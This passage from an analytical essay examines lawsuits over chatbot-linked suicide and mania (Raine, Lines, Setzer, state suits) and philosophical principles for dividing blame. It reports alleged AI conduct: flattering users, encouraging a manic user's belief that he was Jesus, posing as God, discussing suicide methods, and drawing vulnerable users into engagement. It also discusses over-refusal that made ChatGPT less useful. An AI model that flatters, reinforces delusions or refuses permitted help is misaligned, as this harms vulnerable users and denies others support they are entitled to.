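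OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Insurance Journal, the company argued that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said that he was taking a medication that can make suicidal thoughts worse, and that he had broken its terms of use. The table shows how each point, if true, could help the company and what questions it would leave open.

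| OpenAI's argument | How it could help the company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| He had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT | He might have died without it | Whether he would have died when he did |
| He was taking a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts | The medication could be another cause | Whether his condition changed with the medication, the conversations or both |
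| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | The company had safeguards, and they sometimes worked | What the chatbot wrote in its other replies |
| He said that people he turned to had ignored him | Other people may share the fault | Whether the chatbot was also a substantial factor |
| He broke the terms of use | He misused the product | Whether the company could have foreseen the misuse |

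OpenAI's argument about the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts resembles Meta's argument about Kaley's childhood. It would fully answer the claim that ChatGPT gave a healthy boy suicidal thoughts, but it is much weaker against the claim that ChatGPT made a suicidal boy more likely to act on them, because many people have such thoughts for years and never die by suicide. OpenAI would need evidence that the boy would probably have died at about the same time without the chatbot, or with a safer one.

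OpenAI's evidence about his past also comes partly from what he typed to ChatGPT. If he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, the company's system had a plain description of his vulnerability, so OpenAI can't easily cite the disclosure to explain his death and also claim that nobody could have known he was at risk.

Both sides cite counts, but the order and wording of the chatbot's replies matter more than either total. His parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. Some of those mentions may have come in messages urging him to seek help, so the figure doesn't show that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, but these may have done little to reduce the danger if the chatbot gave the alleged guidance in other messages.

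On the terms of use, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Whether that is fair depends on the chat logs. Even if Adam broke the rules, misuse is a complete defence only when a company could not reasonably have foreseen it.

### A plaintiff who disclosed his bipolar disorder

In the Raine case, OpenAI cites the user's earlier condition in its defense. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, made his own condition central to his claim when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco in the summer of 2026. His lawyers describe the suit as the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people, according to *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026).

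Lines says he began by asking ChatGPT about weightlifting and nutrition. He alleges that he later told it about his diagnosis and medication, and that it used this information to draw him further into conversation during a crisis. He says that while he was manic in 2025, the GPT-4o model encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, posed as God, and did not direct him to a doctor or a crisis line when he asked for help. He attempted suicide, and paramedics revived him. He alleges that a few days later the chatbot tried to engage him again and referred to another attempt.

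His case is close to the version of Ruth's story in which she tells the chatbot about her illness in the first week. The main difference is that, by his own account, he was already manic during the worst of the conversations. He says the chatbot "exacerbated" his episode, which makes it an amplifier. OpenAI could therefore prove that he became manic on his own and still lose. If he wins, he should receive compensation for whatever the chatbot made worse, but not for the episode he was having anyway. The compensation should cover the suicide attempt if it would not have happened without the chatbot.

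The disclosure makes it easier for him to argue that the danger to him in particular was foreseeable, and that a reasonable design would have become more cautious in response to the diagnosis. He still has to prove causation, which may be harder because mania often leads to grandiose religious beliefs, and sometimes to suicide attempts, without any chatbot. His lawyers could give his messages to other models that were available in 2025, as Moore and colleagues did with real conversations in DelusionEval. Better replies from those models would help his design claim, but they would not show that he would have listened.

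Lines also alleges that OpenAI's internal research had identified a risk that ChatGPT would worsen loneliness, especially among people with mental health disabilities. If the documents support this, they could help his case as Meta's research on vulnerable adolescents helped Kaley's. He is seeking damages and a court order requiring safeguards, which would benefit users who never sue.

Unlike Kaley, Molly Russell and Adam Raine, Lines was an adult. Mania can impair an adult's judgement at least as much as youth does, which is a good reason to doubt that a company should protect children from its product but leave adults to look after themselves. Jurors may still take that view. No age limit or parental control would have helped Lines, so his claim depends more on how the chatbot behaved.

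### The other chatbot cases

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit of this kind in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to it. She alleged that her son's mental health had declined soon after he began talking to the app's characters in 2023. On her account, the chatbot looks more like a trigger than it does in the case of Adam Raine, whose suicidal thoughts OpenAI says went back years. In January 2026 Garcia and both companies told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the chatbot's role against other causes.

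The case still produced an important early ruling on speech. In May 2025, the judge, Anne Conway, let the product claims about the app's defects proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Chatbot companies may find Section 230 less useful than Meta did, because it covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. But Kaley's lawyers could focus on infinite scroll rather than content, while Raine and Lines depend heavily on what the chatbot wrote and may therefore have more trouble with the First Amendment.

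Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination puts similar cases from different courts before one judge, who can settle common questions such as what documents the company must hand over. Each plaintiff still has to prove specific causation, because the claims remain separate. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

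On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and encouraged delusions, among other harms, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

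These state cases resemble the one in New Mexico. A state can often win a consumer protection claim by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product made a particular person ill. That makes the suits a promising way to change a company's behaviour. But they are poorly suited to determining how much a chatbot contributed to anyone's psychosis or death, so OpenAI could lose all nine and still have a good defence against Ruth's claim.

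### What no court has decided

No jury has yet heard a full case on whether chatbots can cause or worsen psychosis, mania or suicidal behaviour. Before one does, a judge will have to decide which experts it may hear. Judge Kuhl let an expert testify about what social media features can do to children, but researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots. Nobody has a reliable relative risk for chatbots, so a judge who strictly applied the "relative risk above 2" shortcut could keep many claims from a jury, while one who accepted case reports, chat logs and safety tests as enough could let them through.

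Courts have also not decided whether a company knows what a user has told its chatbot. Lines and the Raines both need an answer, and so would Ruth. If courts decide that it does, companies will have strong reasons to make their models respond when a user discloses an illness. They might also have a reason to discourage users from disclosing one, which would leave those users less safe.

No court has separated a chatbot's contribution from an earlier illness when setting damages. The K.G.M. verdict offers little help because the jurors did not have to state how ill she would have been without the apps. A judge in a chatbot case could add that question to the verdict form and ask the jurors to award money only for the harm the chatbot added. The question would be hard to answer, but jurors who apply the aggravation rule already have to make the same estimate privately. If they recorded it on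 the form, an appeal court could check it.

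## Principles for dividing the blame

Even if a jury knew exactly how much harm a chatbot added, it would still have to decide how much blame the company deserves. Philosophers and legal theorists have proposed at least five answers for cases where one person's conduct combines with another's vulnerability. They all wrote before ChatGPT existed, so it helps to test their answers on three versions of Ruth's story. In each version, the chatbot praises her plan night after night, she loses sleep, and the lost sleep takes her over the threshold.

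- The company could not know. Ruth never mentions her illness, the company has tested its chatbot as well as anyone knows how, and nobody has yet reported a case like hers.
- Ruth disclosed her illness. In the first week she tells the chatbot that she has bipolar disorder and that losing sleep can make her manic.
- The company knew its users. Ruth says nothing about her illness, but the company's own data show that thousands of people who use the chatbot each week seem manic or psychotic.

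### Causes and background conditions

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how people choose "the cause" of an event from all the conditions it needed. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, sets out Hart and Honoré's two main principles. The first is that people pick abnormal conditions. A house fire needs oxygen, but people name the short circuit as the cause because oxygen is always there. The second is that people pick free, deliberate human acts.

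Ruth's illness is like the oxygen. She had lived with it for four years without an episode, and the chatbot was what changed that spring. Honoré makes the same point about frail victims in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. People still attribute the injury to the blow when the victim already had a thin skull, however unusual.

Ruth's choice to stay up does not meet Hart and Honoré's conditions for breaking the causal connection, though the company might cite it in its defence. They require a later act to be free, deliberate and informed, and the person to mean to exploit the situation. Ruth stayed up to work on a business, she did not know how readily the chatbot flattered people, and by the fourth week she was hardly free. Honoré also holds that a person can become responsible for someone else's act by advising or encouraging it. He notes that advice can contribute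 to a decision even when nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. This applies to Ruth, who had several reasons to keep working.

The weak point is the word "normal". Hart and Honoré accepted that it depends on context and often on custom. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, the oxygen would be the cause. Chatbots are now so common that a psychiatrist could call Ruth's chatbot use normal and her reaction abnormal. If every company sold a flattering chatbot, flattery would become normal too, and the whole industry could escape responsibility for the harm flattery causes.

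Summers argues that later experiments support both principles, but some of those experiments also show how much moral judgement influences what people choose as the cause. In one, published by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in 2008, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The office rules let assistants take pens but not professors. Participants were much more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem, although both had done the same thing. People who call a chatbot "the trigger" may similarly be expressing a belief that the company broke a rule, in which case their use of the word isn't evidence that it did.

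### Taking the victim as found

The eggshell rule has a moral as well as a legal argument behind it. *Eggshell Economics* (Calandrillo and Buehler, 2013) argues for abolishing the rule, but quotes a fair statement of the case for it, that a weak person has "as much right to protection from bodily harm as a robust athlete". If frailty reduced the damages owed, careless people would pay less for the harm they did to the sick.

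Juries can miss the eggshell rule. *Proximate Cause*, a casebook chapter, includes the case of Loras Benn, who had heart disease and died days after a car accident. The jury awarded $17,000 for his injuries and nothing for his death. An appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly explained the rule.

Calandrillo and Buehler give the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks his thigh bone unusually badly because of an undiagnosed bone disease. The shop could not have foreseen such a bad injury, so it could not work out how much care to take. The customer expects full compensation, so he has less reason to find out about his disease. Calandrillo and Buehler would make wrongdoers pay only for harm they could reasonably foresee, and leave insurance to cover the rest.

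This is a good objection on behalf of a shop, but a weak one on behalf of a company with a million heavy users, which can predict its total harm even if it can't predict who will suffer it. In the invented figures used earlier, the chatbot causes 1,095 extra episodes a year, only 95 of them among sturdy users. At $105,000 each, the full cost is about $115 million. A company that answered only for what happens to sturdy users would face about $10 million and might sensibly decide to change nothing. Once a company knows who uses its product, Calandrillo and Buehler's own rule would make it pay nearly as much as the eggshell rule does. (Ruth also has every reason to avoid mania, whoever pays the hospital.)

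The eggshell rule is a poorer guide to blame. Suppose two companies are equally careless, but only one happens to have a user like Ruth. That company owes more money, but it is hard to see why it deserves more blame. According to a *Book Review* of his *Responsibility and Fault*, Honoré held that people can be responsible for what they bring about without being at fault, and that responsibility depends partly on luck.

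Honoré's distinction applies to the company that could not have known. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, yet we would think badly of a driver who felt no worse than a passer-by. Similarly, a blameless company ought to find out what happened to Ruth, change the product and perhaps help with her costs.

### Shares by contribution

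It can still seem unfair to make a company pay for everything when it added only a little. In the threshold formula, Ruth's illness supplied 6 points, her ordinary stress 2 and the late nights 3. Kaiserman's *Partial Liability* (2017) argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* describes the matching moral intuition that how responsible people are depends partly on how much they contributed, then raises a puzzle about it.

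The degree of causal contribution is hard to measure. The late nights accounted for 3 of Ruth's 11 points, or 27%. But all three causes were necessary, so assigning a third to each is just as defensible, and Shapley shares varied with the scale and how the causes were counted. Some philosophers deny that causation between particular events comes in degrees at all.

Blame also isn't a fixed total to be divided. If two lifeguards are both looking at their phones while a swimmer drowns, and either could have saved him, neither can claim to be only half to blame. The late nights contribute 3 points whether or not Ruth told the company about her illness. Kaiserman would assign no share to a company that did no wrong, which seems correct, but a company that carelessly missed a danger and one that ignored an explicit warning could have equal shares. His principle works better for splitting a bill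 between several wrongdoers than for judging how badly any of them behaved.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A court has to make this comparison after the event, often with poor information. In 1972 the legal scholars Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested an easier task for the court, which is to identify who was in the best position to make the comparison beforehand and act on it, and to make that party bear the cost of the harm.

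Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost, which need not be the party at fault. The Federalist Society's *Best cost avoider* describes a factory whose pollution bothers a nearby household. If the cheapest solution is for the household to move, it should move, even though it harmed no one. The explainer concedes that some people would find this outrageous.

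A chatbot company usually looks like the cheapest avoider, because one change to the model protects every user, but users can take precautions too. Ruth, for example, could have set an alarm for eleven o'clock. Suppose a weekly check by a relative worked as well as the safer design in the earlier example and took $200 worth of time per user each year. For 50,000 vulnerable users, the checks would cost $10 million, compared with $30 million for the redesign. On those figures alone, the users should bear the cost.

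A precaution only works if people take it, though. If a tenth of the vulnerable users arranged these checks, they would prevent 75 episodes instead of 750, and many of the others would never have learned that they needed one. So it matters that Calabresi and Hirschoff looked for the party best placed to decide, who needs information as well as a cheap remedy. When the company could not know about Ruth's illness, she may have been better placed, since she at least knew what lost sleep does to her. Making the company pay anyway would give it a reason to investigate, which is a respectable argument for strict liability but not for blame. But once she has disclosed her illness, the company's chatbot can respond to it at almost no cost, and by the fourth week she is in no condition to weigh the decision herself.

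### Duties to people who depend on us

*Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (Goodin, 1985) argues that our special duties to clients or friends come from their vulnerability to us, whatever we have or haven't promised. People usually explain these duties by saying that we took them on. If Goodin is right, a company can't cancel its duties by writing in its terms of use that the chatbot is not a substitute for care.

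*The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay that quotes Goodin's book at length, explains that people are always vulnerable to particular agents and threats, not simply fragile. Ruth may be capable of running a business and still be vulnerable to a product that agrees with her all night. The duty also depends on who is able to help. When a passenger stops breathing on a plane, a doctor on board has a stronger duty to act than a philosopher who never learned resuscitation. At three in the morning, the company may be the only party able to notice that something is wrong with Ruth. A companion essay, *Professional Responsibilities*, says Goodin traced the duties of doctors and lawyers to their clients' dependence. A chatbot company has not trained or sworn to look after anyone, but some of its users depend on it in a similar way.

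Without limits, the principle gives duties to nearly everyone who could have helped. It could also make a company that wants people to depend on it look good. Goodin cared about which kinds of dependence are acceptable, and he defended the welfare state partly because it can meet conditions for acceptable dependence that individual arrangements often fail to meet. Users are in a weak position when they rely on a company that can alter or withdraw a model at will, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A duty to protect them should include not making them more dependent than necessary.

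### Knowledge, control and profit

The table applies the five principles to the three versions.

| Principle | The company could not know | Ruth disclosed her illness | The company knew its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality and choice | The chatbot is a cause | The chatbot is a cause, and so is the company's failure to make it respond | The chatbot is a cause, unless flattery counts as normal |
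| Victim as found | Nothing owed without a wrong | All the added harm, if the company did wrong | All the added harm, if the company did wrong |
| Contribution | No share without a wrong | A share of uncertain size | The same share as after disclosure |
| Cheapest avoider | Possibly Ruth | The company | The company, for anything a change of design can fix |
| Dependence | No blame for a danger it could not see | A strong duty to Ruth herself | A duty to everyone like her |

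People disagree most about the company that knew many of its users needed protection but didn't know that Ruth was one of them. We blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though the driver doesn't know which child will step into the road. By the same reasoning, not knowing about Ruth doesn't excuse the company, though it might argue that nobody can neglect a stranger.

A better defence is that the company did not know its product was making these users' problems worse, but this only helps for a while. After that, blame depends on what the company did to find out. If it has counted its users in crisis and then decides not to check whether it is harming them, ignorance is a weak defence.

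The distinction between triggering and amplifying matters very little for dividing the blame. A chatbot from the company that could not know may trigger Ruth's mania, but the company deserves hardly any blame. Now suppose she is already manic when she tells a chatbot about her diagnosis, and it urges her to invest her savings. That chatbot is only an amplifier, but its company deserves much more blame if it knew such conversations were common and had a fix it never used. The distinction does matter when a court decides how much of the harm a company must pay for.

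It seems fair that those who profit from selling a product should bear more of its risk. Honoré points out that the law often makes people answer for harm because they bear the risk of an activity, as employers do for their staff. Profit can also be a motive. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson considers whether plaintiffs could allege undue influence, meaning that a chatbot overpowered someone's will. Such a claim requires the influencer to have gained from the person's decision, and Simpson finds it hard to see what the gain would be.

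One possible benefit to the company is a customer who keeps subscribing. According to So, Michael Lines's lawyer alleges that OpenAI used his trust "to intensify engagement rather than protect him". On a flat monthly fee, however, a user who stays up all night costs more to serve, so Ruth's worst weeks may have been bad for business. A decision to keep a sycophantic model because it brings people back would be better evidence, and would be far worse than failing to notice that the model is sycophantic.

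Control is often divided between a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which offers it to the public in a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but suppose Ruth used a business coaching app from a small firm that pays to use another company's model. The developer controls how readily the model flatters. The firm writes the standing instructions, decides whether the app remembers what users disclose, and sends the notification that brings Ruth back at midnight. Ruth controls when she logs off, as long as she is well enough to decide. If the firm told the model to be encouraging at all times, the firm deserves most of the blame. If the developer sold the model as safe for vulnerable people after its own tests had shown otherwise, much of the blame shifts back to the developer.

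### Treating adults as fragile

Sam Altman wrote in August 2025 that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage cannot. He did not want AI to reinforce a fragile person's delusions, but he also called users' freedom a core principle. In September he described OpenAI's approach as treating adult users like adults. In October he acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect mental health had made ChatGPT less useful to many users without mental health problems.

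Safeguards do limit some users' freedom. A novelist may want to write frankly about suicide, and someone awake at three in the morning may want company without a welfare check. But this is a much stronger objection to refusals and monitoring than to honesty. Nobody loses any freedom when a chatbot gives an honest opinion of a business plan, and Ruth would have had more control over her savings if her chatbot had been that honest.

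What Ruth wants when she is well may conflict with what she wants in a crisis. Psychiatric advance directives let people write down, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. A chatbot could offer something similar. In February Ruth might instruct it to stop discussing business after midnight, and to suggest phoning her sister if she writes after midnight three nights in a row. By April she may angrily cancel the instruction, and someone would have to decide in advance whether she can. Letting the cancellation take effect after a day or two seems a reasonable compromise, since Ruth set the rule herself.

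### Stigma

Excusing people because they are vulnerable can lead others to stop treating them as responsible. If everyone accepts that Ruth could not help what she did in April, her bank may doubt her judgement in the years when she is well. *Remoralising vulnerability* (2013), a critique of how British welfare policy uses the word, cites a description of vulnerability as a "get out of jail free card", because it seems to lift blame from people for their own circumstances. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds argue in *Why bioethics needs a concept* that anyone who intervenes to protect "the vulnerable" needs a worked-out idea of vulnerability to justify doing so.

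A company worried about liability could close the account of anyone who mentions bipolar disorder, but that would punish honesty and deprive many people of a useful tool because of a diagnosis. Lines instead asks for safeguards. "We are all vulnerable to OpenAI's neglect," he says in his public statement, adding that the danger is much greater for people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. His demand resembles a wheelchair user's demand for a ramp, because both treat the design as the problem. Lines has a stake in his own case and can't speak for every disabled person, but his argument avoids most of the stigma. It also fits Goodin's idea that people are vulnerable to something in particular.

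### Support that people would lose

If companies get blamed for bad replies but never for unhelpful ones, they will make their chatbots refuse to answer. This could most hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. The Danish records contain almost as many patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively as patients whom chatbots might have harmed.

The product's benefits are a good reason to keep it, but they don't excuse harm the company could have avoided without losing those benefits. A surgeon who has saved nine patients still deserves blame for operating drunk on the tenth. On Goodin's principle, a company can also wrong a despairing user by cutting them off, because the user depends on it at that moment. The company should therefore answer both for causing avoidable harm and for wrongly cutting users off, which also removes the incentive to refuse.

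### Families, clinicians and health systems

Simpson expects companies to argue "buyer beware", meaning that customers must inform themselves, and to blame users who push past safeguards. They could also ask why Ruth's sister or psychiatrist didn't step in, which will sometimes be a fair question. A psychiatrist who knows that lost sleep makes Ruth manic should ask what she does at night and help her plan for it, and by now that should include asking about chatbots. A relative who saw the warning signs and could easily have helped had some duty to try.

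But these people had less information than the companies might suggest. A psychiatrist may see Ruth for twenty minutes every three months, and her sister can't read the chat log. Their duties, like the company's, grow with what they know and can do. If the psychiatrist was careless, that doesn't reduce the blame a careless company deserves, though a court may divide the damages between them.

The health system is the party most likely to escape attention. Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who interviewed Pierre and Simpson and a fierce critic of AI companies, believes that only legal liability is likely to control them. Lawsuits may well improve chatbots, but they are much less likely to shorten a waiting list, because a plaintiff needs a defendant whose particular wrong caused the injury, and a shortage of psychiatrists rarely counts as such a wrong. Goodin thought that societies have collective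 duties to people whom no individual has promised to help. If Ruth was talking to a chatbot at three in the morning because her next appointment was four months away, her government also bears some of the blame, even if no court will ever hear the claim.
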